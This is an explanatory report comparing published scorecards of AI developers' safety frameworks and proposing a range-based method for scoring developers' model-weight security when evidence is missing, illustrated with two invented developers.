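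Companies with less at stake can also publish detailed text. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as the frontier developers got the top mark. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for board oversight. Stelling and colleagues suggest that leading developers could learn from such companies, but also that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, a high score may partly reflect how unlikely a company is to have to keep its promise.

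### How much of SaferAI's score concerns capacity

Only three of the 65 criteria cover the staff, time or expertise behind a promise. Multiplying the weights at each level gives their share of the total.

| Criterion | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own search for unknown risks, including the team's resources and expertise | 25% × 20% × 70% | 3.5% |
| The same search by outsiders | 25% × 20% × 30% | 1.5% |
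| A senior risk officer with enough staff | 25% × 20% × 16.7% | 0.8% |
| Total | | 5.8% |

Even 5.8% is too high a share, because each of these criteria also covers other things, such as whether the company has committed to the search. Almost every company scored zero on the two criteria about unknown risks, so the part of the rating that mentions resources barely distinguishes developers. A more generous rater could count the whole governance dimension, since a company needs clear responsibilities to deliver anything. That would raise the share to 30%, but most of the added criteria concern committees, reporting lines and published information.

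Security for model weights makes up a similarly small share of the total score. The criteria on security measures account for about 4.4% of it, and those on the security a company must reach at each capability threshold account for another 1.7%. Naver scored 0% on the measures, while Amazon scored 74%. If Naver adopted Amazon's text and earned the same score, its total would rise only from 10% to about 13%. A rater judging the promise to keep weights from organised criminals can learn more from these individual marks than from the total.

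The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The paper's marks describe 2025 frameworks, so a rater should look up a company's current mark before using one from the paper. The paper is still the best explanation of what the marks mean.

### Two other scorecards

AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers frameworks and other topics, including the safety research that companies publish. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of that research as evidence in another domain of the index. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, before most of the leading developers rewrote their frameworks, so a rater should treat it as a historical record.

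The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, covers only what developers disclose about their models. Its researchers check 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. Developers averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023. For the next edition, in May 2024, the researchers invited developers to submit information directly, including facts they had not published before, and the average rose to 58. In the 2025 edition it fell to about 40, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators.

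Giving zero for silence is reasonable in the transparency index because the index measures disclosure. The rise to 58 also shows that companies had information they could safely publish, and that they published it when asked. They didn't necessarily become more capable in those seven months. A rater who asks specific questions before publishing may therefore get answers that aren't on company websites.

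### Why Meta and Google DeepMind swap places

Google DeepMind comes well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index and in AI Lab Watch, but SaferAI put Meta one point ahead.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | C | C- |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% |
| SaferAI, modelling how harm could happen | 13% | 41% |
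| SaferAI, required level of security for weights | 63% | 38% |
| SaferAI, security measures for weights | 25% | 10% |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in what each group counts. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. The other two scorecards also credit published research and system cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger. A company can therefore do well on one scorecard for its written policy and on another for its published research without showing that it can protect its weights.

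The one-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too small to rely on. SaferAI's paper has two tables of totals that differ slightly, and OpenAI's governance mark is 35% in one and 39% in the other. The order also depends on weighting the four parts of the rating equally. Google DeepMind leads by seven points on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, and trails by a combined eleven on the other three parts. If risk treatment counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. Google DeepMind scores higher on both of SaferAI's measures of model-weight security, so a rater who used the totals to compare the two companies' security would get the order backwards.

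Counting how many scorecards agree is not a reliable way to settle such differences, because the index and SaferAI's ratings are not independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators that SaferAI developed and evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's own reviewers assign the grades, but they could easily miss a passage in a framework that SaferAI's staff overlooked. The overlap covers one domain of six, so the overall scores are less closely related than the framework grades. A rater can get a more independent second opinion on a framework by reading the framework itself.

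### The case for scoring silence as zero

An economic argument supports giving the lowest mark when a developer doesn't disclose information. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately showed why a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually reveal it, unless the quality is the worst possible.

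Suppose ten developers have security levels of 1 through 10 points, one at each level, and each can prove its own level at no cost. If all ten stay silent, outsiders will assume the average, 5.5, so the developers above the average gain by revealing their levels. Outsiders then lower their estimate for the developers still silent, which gives the best of those a reason to reveal their levels too. This continues until only the developer with 1 point is silent. A rater could then safely read silence as the worst result.

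This reasoning requires that disclosure costs nothing, that outsiders can check what companies say, and that companies care what the audience concludes. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) found that if disclosure has a cost, some companies with good news will also stay silent. With such a cost, each of the ten developers discloses its level only if that level minus the cost is higher than the level outsiders would assume for a silent company.

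| Cost of disclosing | Developers that stay silent | Average security of the silent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Level 1 only | 1 |
| 2 points | Levels 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 points | Levels 1 to 8 | 4.5 |

Silence is a bad sign in every row, because the silent companies always average below 5.5. But with a cost of 4 points it is only a slightly bad sign, and a rater who gave every silent company the lowest mark would badly underrate the one at level 8.

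Describing weight security in detail can be very risky for a company, because the details may help a thief and each specific commitment in a framework is one more that California could fine the company for violating. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. That is a good reason to give a vague framework a lower mark, but it doesn't make the mark a better guide to whether the company's security works.

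The other two conditions are doubtful too. Outsiders can't check most security claims, so a weak developer can write much the same paragraph as a strong one, and the strong one gains less by writing it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud may also care more about the opinion of Chinese regulators than about an American non-profit's grade. Disclosure can be partial even in simple markets, as Alan Mathios found in a 2000 paper on salad dressings. In American supermarkets before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones didn't. The fat content of the unlabelled dressings still varied a good deal, so a shopper could guess that an unlabelled bottle was fatty but not how fatty.

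The AI Safety Index allows a rough test of the same idea. Its current harms domain depends less on what companies choose to disclose, because it includes safety benchmarks run by outsiders and harms documented by journalists and courts. If silence were unrelated to quality, companies that ignored the survey should score about as well in this domain as those that answered. With letter grades converted to points, the five that answered averaged 1.8 and the four that didn't averaged 0.6. So the silent companies seem to be worse, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict.

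Nine companies are too few for this to prove much. The domain also covers privacy and military work, and the reviewers knew who had returned the survey. Each group also has an exception. Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey and got a C-, with benchmark results that reviewers called stronger than expected. Meta returned it and got a D-. A rater who had treated Alibaba Cloud's silence as proof of poor safety would have been wrong about the part outsiders could measure.

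How much a rater can infer from a company's silence depends on what information is missing. A developer can say whether an outside firm audited its security this year, or whether anyone is on duty at night, without helping an attacker much. If competitors disclose such a fact and one company refuses to, its silence deserves some weight. Silence about the design of the network that holds the model weights deserves far less, because publishing that design could help an attacker. SaferAI gives the same 0% in both cases.

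### What ESG ratings show about disagreement

Investors have faced this problem for longer with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The best-known study, *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six rating agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.92.

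Berg and his colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and then calculated how much each cause contributed to the disagreement. Differences in how the agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of it, differences in what they chose to measure for 38%, and differences in weights for 6%. The researchers also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to mark it higher in individual categories.

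SaferAI and the index differ in all three ways. The index covers military use, watermarking and benchmark performance, which SaferAI leaves out. In the domain where they share indicators, the index's reviewers put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta and SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, although the reviewers had later evidence. When two companies are nearly tied, weights matter more here than in the ESG study, as the calculation for Google DeepMind and Meta showed.

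Even so, the overall results look fairly similar. Both groups graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the correlation between their scores for those five is about 0.87. That is much higher than the correlation between the ESG agencies' ratings, but it is based on only five companies, and the raters share some of their evidence. Most of the correlation reflects the undisputed gap between Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI at the bottom.

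Missing data adds to the disagreement among ESG raters. *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data* (2019), by Sakis Kotsantonis and George Serafeim, describes how agencies fill gaps by different methods and reach very different results for the same company. One agency may assume the industry average while another assumes the worst. More disclosure doesn't necessarily solve this. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022), by Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi, found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, probably because there was more to interpret.

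Raters of AI developers should expect the same. If every developer published its security staffing, two raters could still disagree about whether 40 people were enough, but they would be disagreeing about the company's security, and readers could examine their reasons. At present, two raters can give a company different marks just because one assumes the worst about missing information and the other leaves it out of the score.

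A rater using these scorecards will therefore learn more from the evidence than from the grades. The institute publishes the full grading sheets and the companies' survey answers, and SaferAI publishes the passage each mark is based on. A rater can look up the entry for the promised safeguard and see whether the company wrote something weak or nothing.

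## Scoring capacity when evidence is missing

After reviewing certificates, staffing figures, incidents and audits, a rater usually knows a good deal about some requirements and nothing about others. Published scorecards mostly give low marks where evidence is missing. A rater can instead give each requirement a range of scores and carry the ranges through to the total, so that readers can see how much of the result rests on evidence. The method here is an illustration with two invented developers, but its main parts come from published work on missing data and expert judgement.

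### Ranges for missing data

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes how economists can draw conclusions from data with gaps. Suppose a researcher polls 100 people, and 48 say yes, 32 say no and 20 don't answer. If those 20 would all have said no, the true share of yes answers is 48%. If they would all have said yes, it is 68%. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the answers are missing, so polling more people won't narrow it if a fifth of them also stay silent.

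Researchers often avoid the range by assuming that the missing answers resemble the ones they have, which gives 60% here. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) also calls a version of it implausible for voluntary surveys, although survey designers commonly rely on it. An AI developer chooses what to disclose, much as people choose whether to answer a survey.

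A rater can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, so that readers who reject an assumption can use the wider range without it.

The main objection is that the ranges can be too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case ranges for surveys in the 1950s and gave them up because the results were so cautious. Wide ranges can still settle some comparisons. A developer that scores between 40% and 88% is ahead of one that scores between 15% and 35%, whatever the missing facts turn out to be.

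### What each rater writes down

In this example, a score is the share of a requirement that the developer could have in place by the trigger date, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it, everywhere the weights are stored or run). Raters cannot measure partial completion of something like an insider-threat programme, so they should agree on reference points before they start. For detection, 0.5 might mean that qualified staff are on duty at all hours for the public service but not for the training cluster.

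Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) explain a structured way to collect such judgements in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for doctors planning trials in rare diseases, where data are also scarce. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies within the range. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asking for a range helps reduce overconfidence.

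The confidence figure matters because two raters can give the same range with different levels of confidence. Suppose both give 0.5–0.7 with a best estimate of 0.6, but one is 90% confident and the other only 60%. To make the ranges comparable, the less confident rater can widen theirs in proportion. Each side grows from 0.1 to 0.1 × 90 ÷ 60 = 0.15, so the range becomes 0.45–0.75. The adjustment is rough, but without it the two ranges would look equally certain.

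Several pieces of evidence often bear on the same requirement, and the rater can then keep only the scores that all of them allow. Manski gives a medical example in which three doctors' records put a survival rate at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If all three doctors' patients have the same chance of survival, that chance must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The two widest ranges set those limits, so a rater shouldn't ignore vague evidence just because more precise evidence is available.

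An incident that staff noticed within two days might rule out a detection score below 0.4, and the company's admission that one site has no night cover might rule out a score above 0.8. Together they give a range of 0.4–0.8, but only if both facts concern the same systems at about the same time. If two ranges don't overlap, at least one is wrong or describes something else, and the rater needs to find out which before scoring.

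### Two invented developers

Developers A and B have both promised to protect their model weights from organised criminals, which involves the five requirements listed earlier. A has disclosed strong evidence on some of them but nothing about its insider-threat programme. B let an independent auditor examine all five, and the auditor found it mediocre at each.

| Requirement | A's score | Evidence on A | B's score |
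|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on reading the weights | 0.5–0.7 | A SOC 2 report that covers the training cluster but no tests of copying controls | 0.55–0.65 |
| Detection and response | 0.4–0.8 | One incident caught in two days; no night cover at one site | 0.55–0.65 |
| Insider-threat programme | 0–1 | None | 0.55–0.65 |
| Outside attack testing | 0.8–0.9 | Two published tests, a year apart, with the weights as a target | 0.55–0.65 |
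| Control of suppliers | 0.3–1.0 | A list of cloud partners, but no contracts | 0.55–0.65 |

With equal weights, A's lowest possible average is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.40, and its highest is (0.7 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.88. A's rating is therefore 40–88%, and B's is 55–65%. Of the 48 points in A's range, the insider programme accounts for 20, suppliers for 14, detection for 8, access limits for 4 and outside testing for 2. The rater can use this breakdown to decide what to ask A about first.

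These percentages are not probabilities, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance that the weights stay safe. The ends of A's range are less likely than the middle, because A reaches 88% only if all five scores are as high as possible. But the rater can't assume that the errors will cancel out, since someone who is too generous about suppliers is probably too generous about detection as well.

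Most readers will want a single figure, and the simplest uses the midpoint of each range. This gives B 60%. A's midpoints on the four requirements with evidence are 0.6, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.65, and its total depends on how the rater treats the fifth.

| Treatment of A's undisclosed insider programme | Calculation | A | B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 2.7 ÷ 5 | 54% | 60% | B |
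| Count it as half | 3.2 ÷ 5 | 64% | 60% | A |
| Drop it from the average | 2.7 ÷ 4 | 67.5% | 60% | A |

Every row uses the same evidence, so a rater who published only one of these figures would decide the ranking by choosing the rule.

Each rule has a different flaw. A rater who counts silence as zero would give A 54%, even if its programme deserved 0.75 and the correct total was 69%. Dropping the requirement treats the hidden programme as if it were as good as the average of the other four, which rewards hiding a bad one. If A's programme deserved only 0.2, disclosing it would bring A's score down to 58%, while keeping quiet would leave it at 67.5%. Counting silence as half gives the same mark to a programme that a rater has examined and found mediocre as to one that nobody outside the company has seen.

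The score at which the ranking changes is more useful to readers. With the other midpoints fixed, A beats B if A's insider programme scores more than 0.3. Readers can argue about whether a company that has passed two serious outside tests is likely to have a programme at least that good. Someone who thinks A would have mentioned a good programme could cap the score at 0.5, which would reduce A's range to 40–78%. The rater can publish that narrower range next to the original and state the assumption.

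Better evidence helps a rater more than any assumption does. Manski points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the choice between a strong conclusion and a credible one. Suppose an independent firm examines A's insider programme and attests to facts that the rater scores at 0.7–0.8. A's range then narrows from 40–88% to 54–84%, and its midpoint becomes 69% without any rule about silence.

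The two developers' ranges still overlap, because A could score as low as 54% on the current evidence. Suppliers now account for 14 of the remaining 30 points, so the rater should ask for the contracts next. If the firm isn't independent of A, the rater should use a wider range than 0.7–0.8.

### Average or weakest requirement

An average score suits a rater who wants to know how much of the security programme a developer could build, or whether it has made progress since last year. It is a poor guide to whether the promise will hold, because a thief needs only one way in. When failing one requirement would break the promise, the rater should use the weakest score. When either of two options would be enough, such as covering nights with the developer's own staff or with a hired monitoring firm, the rater should use the better score.

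A's weakest score could be as low as 0%, since the insider programme might not exist. It can't be higher than 70%, because A scores at most 70% on access limits. A's range is therefore 0–70%. After the attestation, the supplier score sets the lower end, and the range becomes 30–70%. B stays at 55–65%.

| | A before the attestation | A after the attestation | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 40–88% | 54–84% | 55–65% |
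| Weakest of the five | 0–70% | 30–70% | 55–65% |

Outside attack testing fits this rule less well than the other requirements do, because a test finds weaknesses without fixing them. A developer that skips testing hasn't opened a new route for a thief, but the rater should be less sure of its other scores. A rater could reasonably leave testing out of the weakest-score calculation. Doing so doesn't change A's weakest score, because testing is its strongest requirement.

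Suppose a government department has to choose one of the two developers to run a model trained on sensitive data. Manski describes two ways of choosing when the ranges overlap. A cautious buyer can pick the developer with the better worst case, which is B in every column of the table. Alternatively, the buyer can pick the developer whose score could fall short of the other's by the least. On the averages before the attestation, A could score up to 65 − 40 = 25 points below B, and B could score up to 88 − 55 = 33 points below A, so the buyer should choose A.

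The same calculation on the weakest scores favours B. A's weakest score could be up to 65 points lower than B's before the attestation and 35 points lower after it, while B's could be at most 70 − 55 = 15 points lower than A's. If the buyer cares about theft through the weakest point, both methods therefore lead to B, even after the attestation, although A has the higher average on two of the three rules for silence.

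Using the weakest score as the overall rating has drawbacks too. One harsh judgement can decide it, so the rater should check the lowest score more carefully than the rest. A developer that scores 0.3 on suppliers and 0.9 on everything else gets the same rating as one that scores 0.3 throughout, although the first has much less left to fix. Since few developers disclose anything about insider threats, most ranges would start at zero. The rater can deal with the last two problems by publishing the average alongside the weakest score.

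### Two raters scoring separately

At least two people should score each requirement and write down their reasons before they see each other's answers. In the method that Jiang and colleagues describe, which is much like a Delphi study, the raters then hold an anonymous discussion and score again in private. They don't have to agree, because their second scores are combined mathematically into a group estimate. Anonymity doesn't help when there are only two raters, so they should at least exchange written reasons before they talk.

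Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, which is probably out of reach for most organisations that rate AI developers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop whose participants were concerned that few people understand both AI development and the risks in question. The work is also slow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert made 50 estimates for a single ransomware model, and the process took weeks or months. Scoring nine developers on five requirements would take 45 estimates per rater for each promise.

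Seniority is a poor basis for choosing raters. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that in many fields, years of experience and peer recommendations don't predict who makes accurate judgements. Choosing raters this way can also produce a group with shared blind spots.

Averaging can hide a disagreement. If one rater gives A's suppliers 0.2–0.4 and the other gives them 0.7–0.9, the average is 0.45–0.65, which neither of them believes. That range is also as narrow as each rater's own, so it looks as precise as if they had agreed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the median to limit the effect of extreme answers, but with two raters the median and the average are the same. If the raters still disagree after discussion, they should publish 0.2–0.9 with both sets of reasons.

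Agreement between raters can also mislead. Two colleagues who read the same news story will probably give similar scores, so their agreement adds little to what the story reported. To make the second score more informative, one rater could start from the developer's documents and the other from incident reports, court papers and outside tests.

### A reply from the developer

The rater should send each developer its draft scores, the evidence behind them and a short list of questions, with a fixed deadline of perhaps two weeks. Developers can then correct factual mistakes and fill some gaps. The rater would ask A whether anyone independent has reviewed its insider-threat programme in the past year.

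Developers' replies tend to push scores upwards, because a developer will point out the mistakes that hurt it and has little reason to mention the ones that help. If a draft contains two errors that lower the score and two that raise it, the published version may contain only the two that raise it. The rater can reduce this bias by asking for evidence on the high scores too, and by having the second rater recheck them while the developer is replying.

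A confident reply can also raise a score without adding evidence. If A writes that its insider-threat programme is "mature", the rater still has only a self-report and should leave the range at or near 0–1. If A admits it has no such programme, the rater can reasonably lower the top of the range. If a developer shows the rater a confidential document, the rater should state in the published rating that the document exists and how much it changed the score, since readers can't check it.

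When a developer doesn't reply, the rater should publish on the planned date anyway and record that the developer had the chance to respond. Waiting for an answer would let any developer delay a bad rating by not replying.

### An expiry date

Ratings go out of date faster for some requirements than for others. Both the Future of Life Institute and Stelling et al. state which evidence their grades cover, but readers still have to work out whether a grade still holds after later events.

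A rater can give each rating an expiry date, such as six months after the evidence cutoff, and list events that would end it sooner. These might include a new version of the framework, a break-in at the developer, a new data centre that holds the weights, or a model that crosses the threshold.

If the expiry date is too far off, readers will rely on a score from before a major incident. If it is too close, a small rating organisation won't have time to redo the work, and most of its ratings will have lapsed at any given time. The rater also has to decide what happens to old evidence. Throwing out A's attestation after a year would return its insider score to 0–1, which is too drastic because the programme probably still exists. Widening the score from 0.7–0.8 to 0.4–0.9 would give A an average of 48–86%, compared with 54–84% when the attestation was new. How much to widen is a matter of judgement,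 and the rater should decide it before knowing which developers it will affect.

### Separate results for capacity, willingness and transparency

The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric grades feasibility, compliance and transparency separately. Raters should likewise score capacity separately from transparency, so that a developer does not lose marks twice for the same decision not to publish. If a rater gave developer A zero for its undisclosed insider programme and also marked it down for transparency, A would lose both 20 capacity points and a transparency mark.

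Conversely, a rater who admires a company's openness may give it higher marks for skill, as Berg and his colleagues found among ESG agencies. Scoring capacity first, and having someone else score willingness and transparency, should reduce this bias. Those two also need their own evidence. For willingness, the rater can list the developer's earlier dated promises and record which it kept. For transparency, the rater can mostly count what is and isn't disclosed. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a study of AI agents that found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields.

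For the two invented developers, the published entry might look like this, with A's attestation included.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, average | 54–84% | 55–65% |
| Capacity, weakest requirement | 30–70% (suppliers could be lowest) | 55–65% |
| Willingness | Kept one of three earlier dated promises | Kept all three |
| Transparency | Evidence on all five requirements, one of them only after the rater asked | Full audit report published |
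| Largest gap | Supplier contracts | None above 10 points |
| Lapses | In six months, or at the next change of framework | In six months, or at the next change of framework |

Readers may still combine the separate ratings into a total. Alaga and colleagues expect them to do this even when graders refuse to give one, and to weight every criterion equally. A rater can make that harder by giving willingness in words and transparency as a count, so that only capacity has a percentage. A newspaper may still print A's 84% on its own. The rater can't prevent that, but it would be less likely if the rater's headline gave both ends of the range for the weakest requirement.
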